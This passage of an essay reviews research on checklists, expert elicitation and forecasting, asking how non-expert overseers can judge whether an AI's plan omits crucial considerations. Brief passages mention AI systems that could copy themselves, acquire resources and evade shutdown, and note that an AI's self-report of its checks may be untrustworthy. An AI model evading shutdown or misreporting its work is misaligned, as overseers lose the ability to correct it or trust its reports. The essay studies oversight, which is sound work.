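*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports this effect in 59 junior doctors at Stanford University. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" received 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the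 short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. In terms of the formula, the support for everything other than gastroenteritis was 2.2 times the support for gastroenteritis (69/31) on the short list and 5.3 times (84/16) on the long one.

Appendicitis is a classic cause of such pain, so these doctors knew about the missing diagnoses, but they gave those diagnoses too little weight until they saw the names. A manager who has never heard of a condition can't benefit from the reminder in the same way.

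### Pooling experts' lists

One remedy is to ask several experts. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. Many Delphi studies begin with an open round in which the experts propose the items they will later rate. Some newer methods, such as the statistician Roger Cooke's "classical model", also test the experts on quantities the organisers already know, and give more weight to the experts who estimate these well.

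Such tests work for estimates but not for the choice of what to estimate, because organisers could mark a list of variables for completeness only if they already had the complete list. Research on these methods has mostly examined estimates, so there is much less evidence on whether the methods help experts choose the right variables.

Bond and colleagues describe one case from the mid-1990s, when Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, interviewed 12 executives about what the new company Seagate Software should aim for. He prompted them with headings such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 objectives, but the average executive named only 14, and just one named more than half. The managers later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted.

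The counts for each objective show why pooling should combine everyone's lists rather than keep only what most people proposed. Only five of the 39 objectives were named by more than half of the executives, so a majority rule would have discarded the other 34. Three objectives came from one executive each, and a random panel of six would have had only an even chance of including the executive who named any given one. A Delphi panel can avoid the majority problem by having everyone rate every proposal, so that members only have to recognise a consideration, not think of it themselves. But no pooling method can recover a consideration that nobody thought of.

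### Considerations that reverse the answer

Even a nearly complete list may lack the item that matters most. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls a consideration *crucial* if taking it into account would overturn a conclusion about what to do, rather than just adjust it. He gives the example of a hiker who carefully works out which way to go and how much water to carry, then discovers that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the fine-tuning of the route worthless. A treatment plan fails in the same way if it gives metformin to a patient with severe kidney failure, even if the rest of the plan is careful.

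A longer list can still omit a consideration that would reverse the verdict. Suppose 12 considerations count for a plan and 10 count against it, all with equal weight. The plan comes out ahead by two, so one missing consideration against it with three times the usual weight would reverse the verdict. A plan with three considerations in its favour and none against has a larger margin, despite the shorter list. Whether either verdict is safe depends on how its margin compares with the weight of the missing considerations, and an overseer can't know that weight without knowing what those considerations are.

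Finding a crucial consideration may not settle the question either. Bostrom describes "deliberation ladders", in which each new consideration reverses the conclusion. A citizen decides to vote for the better candidate, but one vote is very unlikely to change the result. The election affects millions of people, though, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may make voting worthwhile. Then again, a close election suggests either that the candidates are about equally good or that voters can't tell which is better, and the citizen may be no better at telling than anyone else. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the reversals end where people happen to stop deliberating. So an overseer could correctly notice that an answer ignores a crucial consideration and still be wrong to reject the answer.

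### Omissions that cost little

Many omissions are harmless. Bostrom expects fewer crucial considerations in ordinary life than in attempts to do the most good for the whole future, because billions of people have already tried to live well and learned from the results. By the same reasoning, doctors should find fewer surprises in a common drug they have prescribed for decades than in a new one or a rare combination of old ones.

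Leaving out a consideration also does little harm when others carry much the same information, as with Dawes's correlated cues. It does no harm when the options don't differ on it. For example, a manager who forgets that the patient wants to take only one tablet a day will choose no worse if every plan meets that wish. Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

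These are good reasons to expect small losses on average, but they are less reassuring about a single plan. An overseer could approve hundreds of metformin plans without asking about the kidneys, then seriously harm a patient with the next one. Bostrom suggests not rushing into actions that can't be undone. An overseer could follow this advice by accepting a shorter list of considerations for a drug that the patient can safely stop than for an operation.

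### Accepting too much

If people recognise about as many further considerations as they list on their own, showing them a long list seems like an easy way to double the number they consider. But they may also accept items that don't matter.

Bond and colleagues found some evidence that people are selective. The full-time students ticked only about half of the 28 business-school objectives. When the researchers added "allows me to mentor other employees" to the internship ratings, an objective that no student had mentioned, students rated it only 2.9 out of 9. But students may set a low bar for ticking an objective. In the 2010 experiment on business schools, students ticked an average of 18 out of 28.

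More importantly, each student was the authority on what mattered to them. A student who ticks "geographic location" can hardly be mistaken about caring where a school is, but a manager who ticks "blood type" as relevant to an antibiotic is wrong. So the finding that people recognise twice as much as they list is strong evidence about values but weak evidence about facts. People can also dismiss facts that are relevant, as half of Lyon and Slovic's participants did with the city's mix of cabs.

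Naming a possibility can also give it too much weight. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man in hospital after a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four covered everything that could happen, so the average probabilities should have added up to about 100%, but they came to 164%. Forgetting can't easily explain this, since doctors don't need to be reminded that a patient might live for five years.

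The same researchers found that a longer list can change what people do. They gave 148 medical students a description of a woman with lupus, an immune disease, who had a fever and a headache, and asked whether to order a head scan. Half the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and 20% of them recommended a scan. The other half read a sentence that also named four more serious conditions but added no facts about the patient, and 32% of them recommended a scan. The longer list may have reminded some students of a real danger, or it may have frightened them into ordering needless scans. Redelmeier and colleagues don't say which recommendation was right, so we can't tell which happened.

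## Do clinical checklists lead to better decisions?

The lupus experiment had no right answer, but other medical researchers have tested lists on cases with a known diagnosis, or have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted a list. Some lists contain steps to carry out, such as counting the sponges after an operation. Others contain diagnoses to consider or features of the case to examine. Decision rules also specify how a doctor combines the findings.

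### Steps to carry out

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms each one aloud, stopping to do so before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, where to operate, antibiotics within the past hour, and a complete count of needles and sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients who had surgery before the checklist was adopted with patients who had it afterwards, at eight hospitals ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania.

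Deaths almost halved, and health services around the world quickly took up the checklist. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, and found no clear benefit. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order.

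| Where | Operations | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 7,688 | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | 215,711 | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Norway, where teams used the whole checklist | 4,475 | 19.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, nor was the fall in deaths in Norway. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario runs from a 20% cut to a 3% rise, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out anything close to a halving.

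In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Lucian Leape of Harvard said Ontario's checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". He also thought three months was too short to see an effect. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures, and often a nurse in the operating room decided whether the team had completed it.

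Checklist records can greatly overstate how often staff do the checks. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. On average, staff dealt with 47% of the checklist items aloud and at the right time, but the patients' records showed 89% of the items ticked. Some of the gap may be checks that staff made silently, which the researchers counted as not done.

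In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a reply to their critics, Urbach and his co-authors argue instead that the eight-hospital study exaggerated the checklist's benefit. The study had no comparison group, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also required many of the steps for years, so the checklist had less to add there.

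The results from individual hospitals give some support to this argument. At one of the eight, 94% of patients already received all six steps that Haynes and colleagues measured. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have been responsible, perhaps better teamwork, extra care because researchers were studying the staff, or chance. At another hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The checklist itself is a more plausible cause there, because antibiotics are known to prevent infections and most of the fall was in infected wounds.

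The Norwegian trial is better evidence than either before-and-after study because it randomised the order in which specialties adopted the checklist. Complications still fell to 12.4% across all operations after adoption, including those where the team skipped part of the list. Orthopaedic operations grew from a third of the sample to over half, but the benefit remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this. The trial isn't conclusive, because it randomised only five specialties. It does suggest that the checklist prevents some complications when teams use it, though expecting it to halve deaths may have been unrealistic.

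Surgeons already know that antibiotics prevent infection, yet staff at the eight hospitals gave them properly to only 56% of patients before the checklist was introduced, and to 83% with it. To the extent that the checklist worked, it did so by getting people to do things they already accepted they should do. An overseer could use a list of steps in the same way, for example to check that an AI looked up a patient's latest kidney results before choosing a dose. But the overseer would need to check directly that the AI had opened the results, rather than rely on the AI's own account.

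### Diagnoses to consider

Using a list of diagnoses is harder, because the user has to decide which one fits the patient. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests, then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100.

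One group of students got no help. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same but also had a printed list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of their six patients. The researchers warned them that the list might not include the right diagnosis.

| Help | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
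| Instruction to write down and rank possibilities | 53% | 65 |
| Instruction, and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| Instruction, and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

Only the difference between 75% and 49% is too large to attribute easily to chance. Telling students to consider alternatives therefore achieved little, while a list helped a great deal if it contained the answer. Students whose list omitted the answer were no more accurate than those without help, and possibly less, but they were significantly more confident. They also spent over a minute longer on each patient without ordering more tests. An overseer who checks a plan against a deficient list may likewise become more confident without judging the plan any better.

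Taking these averages at face value, one can work out how complete a list has to be to do more good than harm. If it contains the right diagnosis in a share *p* of cases, students who use it will be right in a share

0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*)

of them. This exceeds 0.49 once *p* is above about 0.19, so a list would raise average accuracy even if it contained the right diagnosis only one time in five. But the patients who lose out are the ones whose disease isn't on the list. Whoever writes a real list will tend to leave out rare diseases, and a doctor is already likely to miss those.

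Practising doctors may gain less than students, because they can think of more diagnoses unaided. In a 2015 trial by John Ely and Mark Graber, such lists made no significant difference when primary care doctors used them with real patients. The trial is included in *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of trials from AHRQ, a US government health agency. *Diagnostic Errors* reports that trainee oral surgeons with lists made slightly fewer errors than those without, but the difference was not significant.

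### Checking a diagnosis again

A doctor can also use a list after reaching a diagnosis, which is closer to what an overseer does. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013), 15 experienced cardiology fellows read 12 difficult electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They then checked six of their readings without a list and the other six with one. The steps on the list were to calculate the heart rate, confirm the rhythm, look for enlarged chambers and signs of poor blood supply, and measure certain intervals. The list did not include any diagnoses.

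Checking without the list improved eight of 89 readings and made seven worse, so the fellows' errors fell by only 1.8%. Checking with it improved 19 of 89 and made four worse, and errors fell by 19.2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all the fellows checked without the list first and used different ECGs for the two checks. They also took 63 seconds per check with the list and 35 without it, although a list may help partly by making people take more time.

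A randomised comparison was less encouraging. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, gave 61 trainee doctors a list of ECG features, a list of common mental errors (such as looking only for evidence that supports one's first idea), or just an instruction to check carefully. Neither list significantly reduced mistakes overall. The list of mental errors didn't help even with ECGs chosen to provoke those errors. Trainees changed only 97 of 1,220 readings, and the changed readings contained as many mistakes afterwards as before. The ECGs were easier than in 2013, so trainees may have had fewer mistakes to catch.

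AHRQ's table also includes a study of junior doctors who used a checklist when examining patients' hearts. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but only if they could gather more information while using the list. That makes sense if a checklist mainly tells people where to look, since this helps only if they can find something new there. A manager who has the AI's plan but no access to the patient's records would be in the same position as the doctors who couldn't gather more information.

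Systematic reviews have had little evidence beyond these few experiments. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* covers four studies of checklists, with mixed results. Two of the favourable studies are the 2013 ECG study and the heart examination study.

On the whole, lists that name features or diagnoses have done better than general reminders to think again, though not reliably. A warning did help students list more of their own objectives, but they only had to search their memories, and a reminder can't supply knowledge that someone doesn't have. The Berlin students wrote down fewer than four diagnoses per patient on average, about as many as doctors in earlier studies had considered without any prompt.

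### Rules that fix the combination

The Ottawa ankle rules tell doctors when an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Around 1990, Ian Stiell and his colleagues recorded 32 findings in 750 patients and looked for the few that best separated fractures from sprains. Under the rule they arrived at, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray if at least one of three things is true:

- pressing on the back edge or tip of the outer ankle bone hurts
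- pressing on the same parts of the inner ankle bone hurts
- the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.

A simple list might include tenderness, swelling, bruising and whether the patient can walk. Two doctors could agree that all of these matter and still disagree about whether to X-ray a swollen ankle that the patient can walk on. The rule settles the question, because swelling doesn't count and a patient with none of the three findings goes home without an X-ray. In Dawes's sums, a good score on one cue can make up for a bad score on another, but under the rule a patient who walks well still needs an X-ray if the bone is tender.

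In 2003, Lucas Bachmann and colleagues reviewed 27 studies with more than 15,000 patients. They concluded that the rules, which also cover the middle of the foot, miss hardly any fractures and should cut unnecessary X-rays by 30 to 40%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and doctors following the rules X-ray all 100 along with 540 of the other 900. The remaining 360 patients avoid an X-ray, but only 16% of the 640 who are X-rayed have a fracture. Doctors can therefore rely on the rules to exclude a fracture, but not to diagnose one.

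A manager could apply part of this rule without medical training. If an AI sent a patient home without an X-ray although the patient couldn't take four steps, the manager would have good grounds to object. To approve a decision not to X-ray, the manager would need someone to press on the right parts of the bone and report whether they were tender. The manager would also have to know when not to use the rule, since a patient who is drunk or has numb feet may not feel the tenderness.

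Users of the rule don't have to judge weights because its designers, like Einhorn, could fit it to known outcomes. They also built it for a single yes-or-no decision about a common injury. Nobody can build such a rule for every treatment plan an AI might write, and designers would have much less evidence to learn from where outcomes take years or depend on many other things.

### Auditing someone more expert

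There appears to be no study in which reviewers used a checklist to audit the decisions of people more expert than themselves. Doctors do audit diagnoses with a structured form called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. As *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* explains, reviewers rate 12 statements about the diagnostic process from 1 to 7. They use these ratings to form an overall impression, rather than adding them up, and record it in a thirteenth item, which is used to determine whether there was an error.

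This form still relies on reviewers who can judge the answer. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two experienced internists each filled in the form separately after training. They took disagreements and uncertain cases to senior internists and consulted other specialists when necessary. A hospital manager could read the 12 statements but would have no sound basis for giving the thirteenth rating.

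Patients are the closest equivalent to lay overseers in this research. Norwegian researchers have developed a checklist for people about to have surgery. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* describes 26 items to go through before surgery and 22 afterwards, on subjects such as medicines, complications and follow-up. The checklist encourages patients to ask staff about anything missing. *Surgical patients’ experiences with the Patients’ Safety Checklist (PASC)* draws on interviews with 31 patients. Patients described becoming more aware of what to speak up about and then making sure their medicines were in order.

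Like the companies and residents who took officials to court, these patients have a strong reason to look for what others have missed. They also know things about themselves that staff may not. But the checklist only helps them find out whether they are prepared and informed. It doesn't help them judge whether the surgeon has chosen the right operation. There is little evidence so far on whether such lists improve patients' health. *Feasibility of implementing a surgical patient safety checklist* mentions only two earlier studies of how well patient-completed checklists work, one of which found fewer readmissions to hospital.

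The Copenhagen nurses who ticked off the surgical checklist were also recording whether surgeons and anaesthetists had done their part. Their records were unreliable, but the nurses were part of the team and had other work to do during the operation. An independent reviewer with time to watch might have kept more accurate records, at least on items that anyone can see or hear.

### What a list does for the person using it

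In the Berlin experiment, nearly all of the improvement came from students considering diagnoses they would otherwise have missed, rather than from choosing better among those they considered. Students who had a list with the right diagnosis wrote it down as a possibility in 89% of cases and gave it as their answer in 75%. Students who only had the instruction wrote it down in 69% and gave it in 53%. The gap between considering the right diagnosis and choosing it was about 15 percentage points in both groups.

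The people using the checklist could use its reminders because they had studied medicine for more than three years and could test each possibility against the patient's results. The same list would help the hospital manager notice that a plan leaves something out, but it would not show whether a consideration counts for or against the plan in this case, or how much.

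## Do forecasters know which questions bear on the outcome?

Forecasters have to decide what to look into before anyone can know the answer. Someone forecasting whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month might ask whether the patient lives alone or can afford their medicines. A month later, anyone can check the forecast. After enough patients, they can also check whether those who lived alone came back more often. Researchers could therefore score a forecaster's choice of considerations separately from the forecast itself. In the most detailed studies, researchers have asked forecasters which considerations they expect to matter, but haven't scored those choices against outcomes.

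### How far an answer should move a forecast

*Value of information* measures how much someone expects the answer to a smaller question to change their forecast on a bigger one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%.

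Her forecast if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers. Today's 20% has to be the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, so the other forecast must be

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

The answer will move Alice's forecast up by 8 percentage points or down by about 4. If her forecast would stay at 20% with either answer, the question would be worth nothing to her.

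To put a single number on this, let *p* be the current forecast. The size of a move from *p* to *x* is

D(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))

which is zero when the forecast stays put and grows as it moves away. If the event has probability *q*, and the forecast would become *a* if it happened and *b* if it didn't, the value of information is

*q* D(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *q*) D(*b*, *p*)

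With natural logarithms, Alice's question is worth 0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615, or about 0.0104. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.500, so the question would remove about 2.1% of her uncertainty. The percentage lets us compare her with someone who starts from a very different forecast. A question about an event with only a 1% chance of happening would be worth 2.3% if the event would raise Alice's forecast to 90%.

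To judge that a question is relevant, Alice only has to think that its answer would move her forecast, but to estimate its value of information she also has to say which way the forecast would move and how far. That estimate depends entirely on her own beliefs. For example, a manager who was convinced that blood type determines which antibiotic works would put a high value on learning the patient's blood type.

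### Questions that experts suggested

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, used this measure in *Conditional Trees* to test whether experts can supply better questions than the ones people already forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then spent most of an hour thinking of events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, usually one event for each of three dates. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the forecast that would follow from each.

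The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters, who all thought extinction unlikely, spent about a minute rating each one. The same eight later spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter set, and also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

| Question | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
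|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI kill over a million people without the world's response reducing the risk? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, does AI stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does OpenAI announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence? | Websites | 0.28% |
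| Does an AI pass a particular Turing test before 2030? | Websites | 0.27% |
| By 2030, does AI buy over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself? | Interviews | 0.02% |

Among questions about events up to 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The difference was about as large for questions about later events, but not statistically significant.

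The comparison is somewhat biased in the experts' favor, because the superforecasters' own snap ratings had helped decide which interview questions reached the final survey, while the website questions were chosen by popularity. The researchers also included two interview questions picked at random from those that had rated poorly. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best of the popular questions. So an hour with an expert didn't guarantee an informative question, and much of the advantage may have come from having skilled forecasters screen the suggestions.

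The rating of the question about AI stopping people from voting or travelling comes mostly from one superforecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of their estimate of the risk therefore came from scenarios in which this event happens, which made the question worth 25% of the maximum to them. Without their answer, the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, but the interview questions for 2030 would still be several times as informative as the popular ones.

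A weak result from the same study matters more for oversight. The experts were too busy to rate all 75 questions, so five colleagues who knew their views well stood in for them at the sorting stage. For events up to 2030, the stand-ins' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own ratings. For later dates, the two agreed moderately well. Only four to six experts rated each question, so chance may explain a good deal of this. But these stand-ins worked on AI risk and had talked with the experts at length, and a hospital manager would find it much harder to guess what a kidney specialist would want to know.

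The two groups even disagreed about whether the same answer should raise or lower their worry about extinction. One question asked whether by 2070 there would still be no AI that was both as capable as a person across many subjects and aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people wanted. On average, a yes would make the experts 1.5 times as worried but reduce the superforecasters' worry by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that nobody had built such a capable AI at all. A yes could also mean that a capable AI existed but was not aligned, so anyone who put "no aligned AI" on a checklist would have to say which they meant.

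Asking about these events may also have changed the forecasts. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events, and their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, up from 0.25%. Two people account for the rise, and they may have reacted to news in the months between the surveys. The exercise may instead have had an unpacking effect, in which possibilities seem more likely once someone spells them out.

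### What would change the minds of two opposing groups

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure to study a disagreement. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

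The participants proposed 33 near-term questions. For some of them, the table gives the share of uncertainty that the answer would remove for the median member of each group.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
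| Do independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do top superforecasters expect a technology that could wipe out humanity by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Does the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 0% | 0% |

The question about independent testers was one of the best at reducing disagreement between the groups. Its answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement would remain whatever happened by 2030.

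This could mean that the participants failed to find the best questions, but there are other explanations. One is that 2100 is a long way off. Another is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their mind much, because even a 10% chance of moving to 1% would account for the whole 0.1%. The groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, which included a large fall in population or well-being. No event before 2030 could show much about whether AI will cause a disaster in 2500.

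Each group could summarise the other's arguments in much the same terms the other used, so the problem doesn't seem to have been ignorance of the other side's considerations. The sceptics knew, for example, that their opponents worried about competition making AI developers careless, but they gave that worry less weight, as Dawes and Ross would both have predicted. But the groups also differed in what they remained uncertain about. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the questions that would be most informative to one group were mostly different from those that would be most informative to the other.

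Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That question is sensible, but it isn't a consideration about AI. The participants were relying on others to notice whatever turned out to matter, much as the American judges were most comfortable with criteria that let them rely on other scientists.

The wording of a question could also make a consideration that both groups cared about seem worthless. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Yet a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this tendency had no value for the median member of either group. One participant said such a demonstration would be easy to produce.

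These results can't show that either group was right about what matters. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions are settled in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. That would test whether people can predict their own opinions, but the outcome will stay unknown until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) accepts that nobody can objectively score how much a question bears on such a distant outcome, and proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments of it. This would reward careful thought if the other forecasters are thoughtful, but it would also reward shared mistakes. In the cab problem, for example, someone could score well by predicting that most people would call the city's mix of cabs irrelevant.

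### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasts about the next few months avoid this difficulty, because researchers can compare people's reasons with the accuracy of their forecasts. Christopher Karvetski, Philip Tetlock and colleagues did this in 2022, using software to analyse written rationales from several geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared conflicting views and tried to reconcile them, and more often referred to comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases. Training and teamwork, which make forecasts more accurate, made people's rationales more like those of the best forecasters.

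Many people overlook comparison classes, so this is some evidence that good forecasters are better at choosing what to look at. Reconciling conflicting points has more to do with combining considerations than with choosing them. The link between rationales and accuracy is also only a correlation. People who put more effort into a forecast may both write better rationales and make better predictions, without the rationales causing the accuracy.

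In 2020, Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy showed that a model could also identify skilled forecasters from their language alone, using measures such as how much uncertainty their writing expressed. An overseer might use such signs to decide which human forecaster to trust. These signs would be much less useful with an AI, which can write like a careful forecaster regardless of what it has considered.

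Other work suggests that good forecasters often stand out for their consistency. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) analysed four years of tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. They divided the gains in accuracy into less bias, more information and less *noise*, or random variation in people's judgments. A forecaster can reduce noise without thinking of any new considerations. Less noise was important in all three methods they studied: training people, putting them in teams and picking out the most talented. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists improved on the psychologists' own judgments by removing the same kind of variation.

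### Dividing a question and sorting the evidence

Forecasters can also use considerations by breaking a forecast into parts, estimating each one, and combining the results. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this in 1994 in experiments where 280 people worked on ten numerical problems. People could estimate each answer by multiplying several smaller estimates. Breaking up the problem helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of. Otherwise it often made estimates less accurate.

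That makes sense, because multiplying can magnify errors as well as cancel them. If someone overestimates each of three parts by 20%, their answer will be 73% too high. Estimating the parts may help a person who knows something about them but has no feeling for the size of the answer, while someone who already has a fair idea of the answer may lose accuracy by replacing it with three guesses.

A person doesn't have to break a question into parts alone. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on comparing people's beliefs, suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's reasoning and filling in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. An overseer could do this with an AI's list of considerations. But they would have to supply the probabilities, which is the part a hospital manager is least able to do, and their model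 would lack whatever the list leaves out.

Intelligence analysts have a more elaborate procedure called the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst writes the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it doesn't help in choosing between them, and then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Analysts who follow the procedure have to judge which evidence is relevant before they choose an explanation.

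In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned this procedure with colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from evidence, and the researchers could calculate what that evidence implied. The analysts who used the procedure were better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Both groups were also prone to unpacking effects, in which a possibility is judged more likely when it is split into parts. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in a related paper that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the procedure might make judgments less consistent.

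Few other experiments measure how well the same people both select and combine information, and this one fits Dawes's view well. The analysts had improved at selecting information but gained nothing from it, apparently because they still combined it badly. Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61% without anyone having to select better information.

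### Language models that list reasons

Developers often make language models write down considerations before forecasting. In a 2024 system by Danny Halawi, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, a model searched the news, then followed instructions to list reasons why the answer might be no and reasons why it might be yes, judge their strength, and settle on a probability. The system was nearly as accurate overall as the crowd on forecasting websites. But the search for news, further training and averaging several forecasts all contributed, so its success doesn't show that listing reasons helped.

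Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested instructions more directly, trying 38 different prompts on four models. Most made a negligible difference. Telling a model to consider base rates helped slightly, but telling it to reason by Bayes' rule made its forecasts noticeably worse. Those models are well behind today's, and newer ones usually reason at length before answering, even when not asked to. Still, the results are much like those for the Berlin medical students, who did barely better when told to consider alternatives.

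A forecasting bot also depends on the software and instructions its developer builds around the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a programme that compares AI and human forecasters, runs tournaments in which developers enter their own bots. After the autumn 2025 tournament, 39 developers answered the *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*. The survey suggests that once everyone uses a leading model, the way a developer sets up the bot makes a much larger difference. But the developers may differ in many ways, so the survey can't show whether a better list of reasons would improve a bot's forecasts.

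Bots now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that are settled within months. A typical question, from *FutureEval Spring Results*, is how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, so choosing which bots to pool helped more than pooling many of them.

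The tournament scores only the probabilities, so a bot that forecasts well loses nothing for listing poor considerations. The narrowing gap shows that bots have become good at forecasting, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell a person which considerations decided the outcome.

### Good forecasts from borrowed considerations

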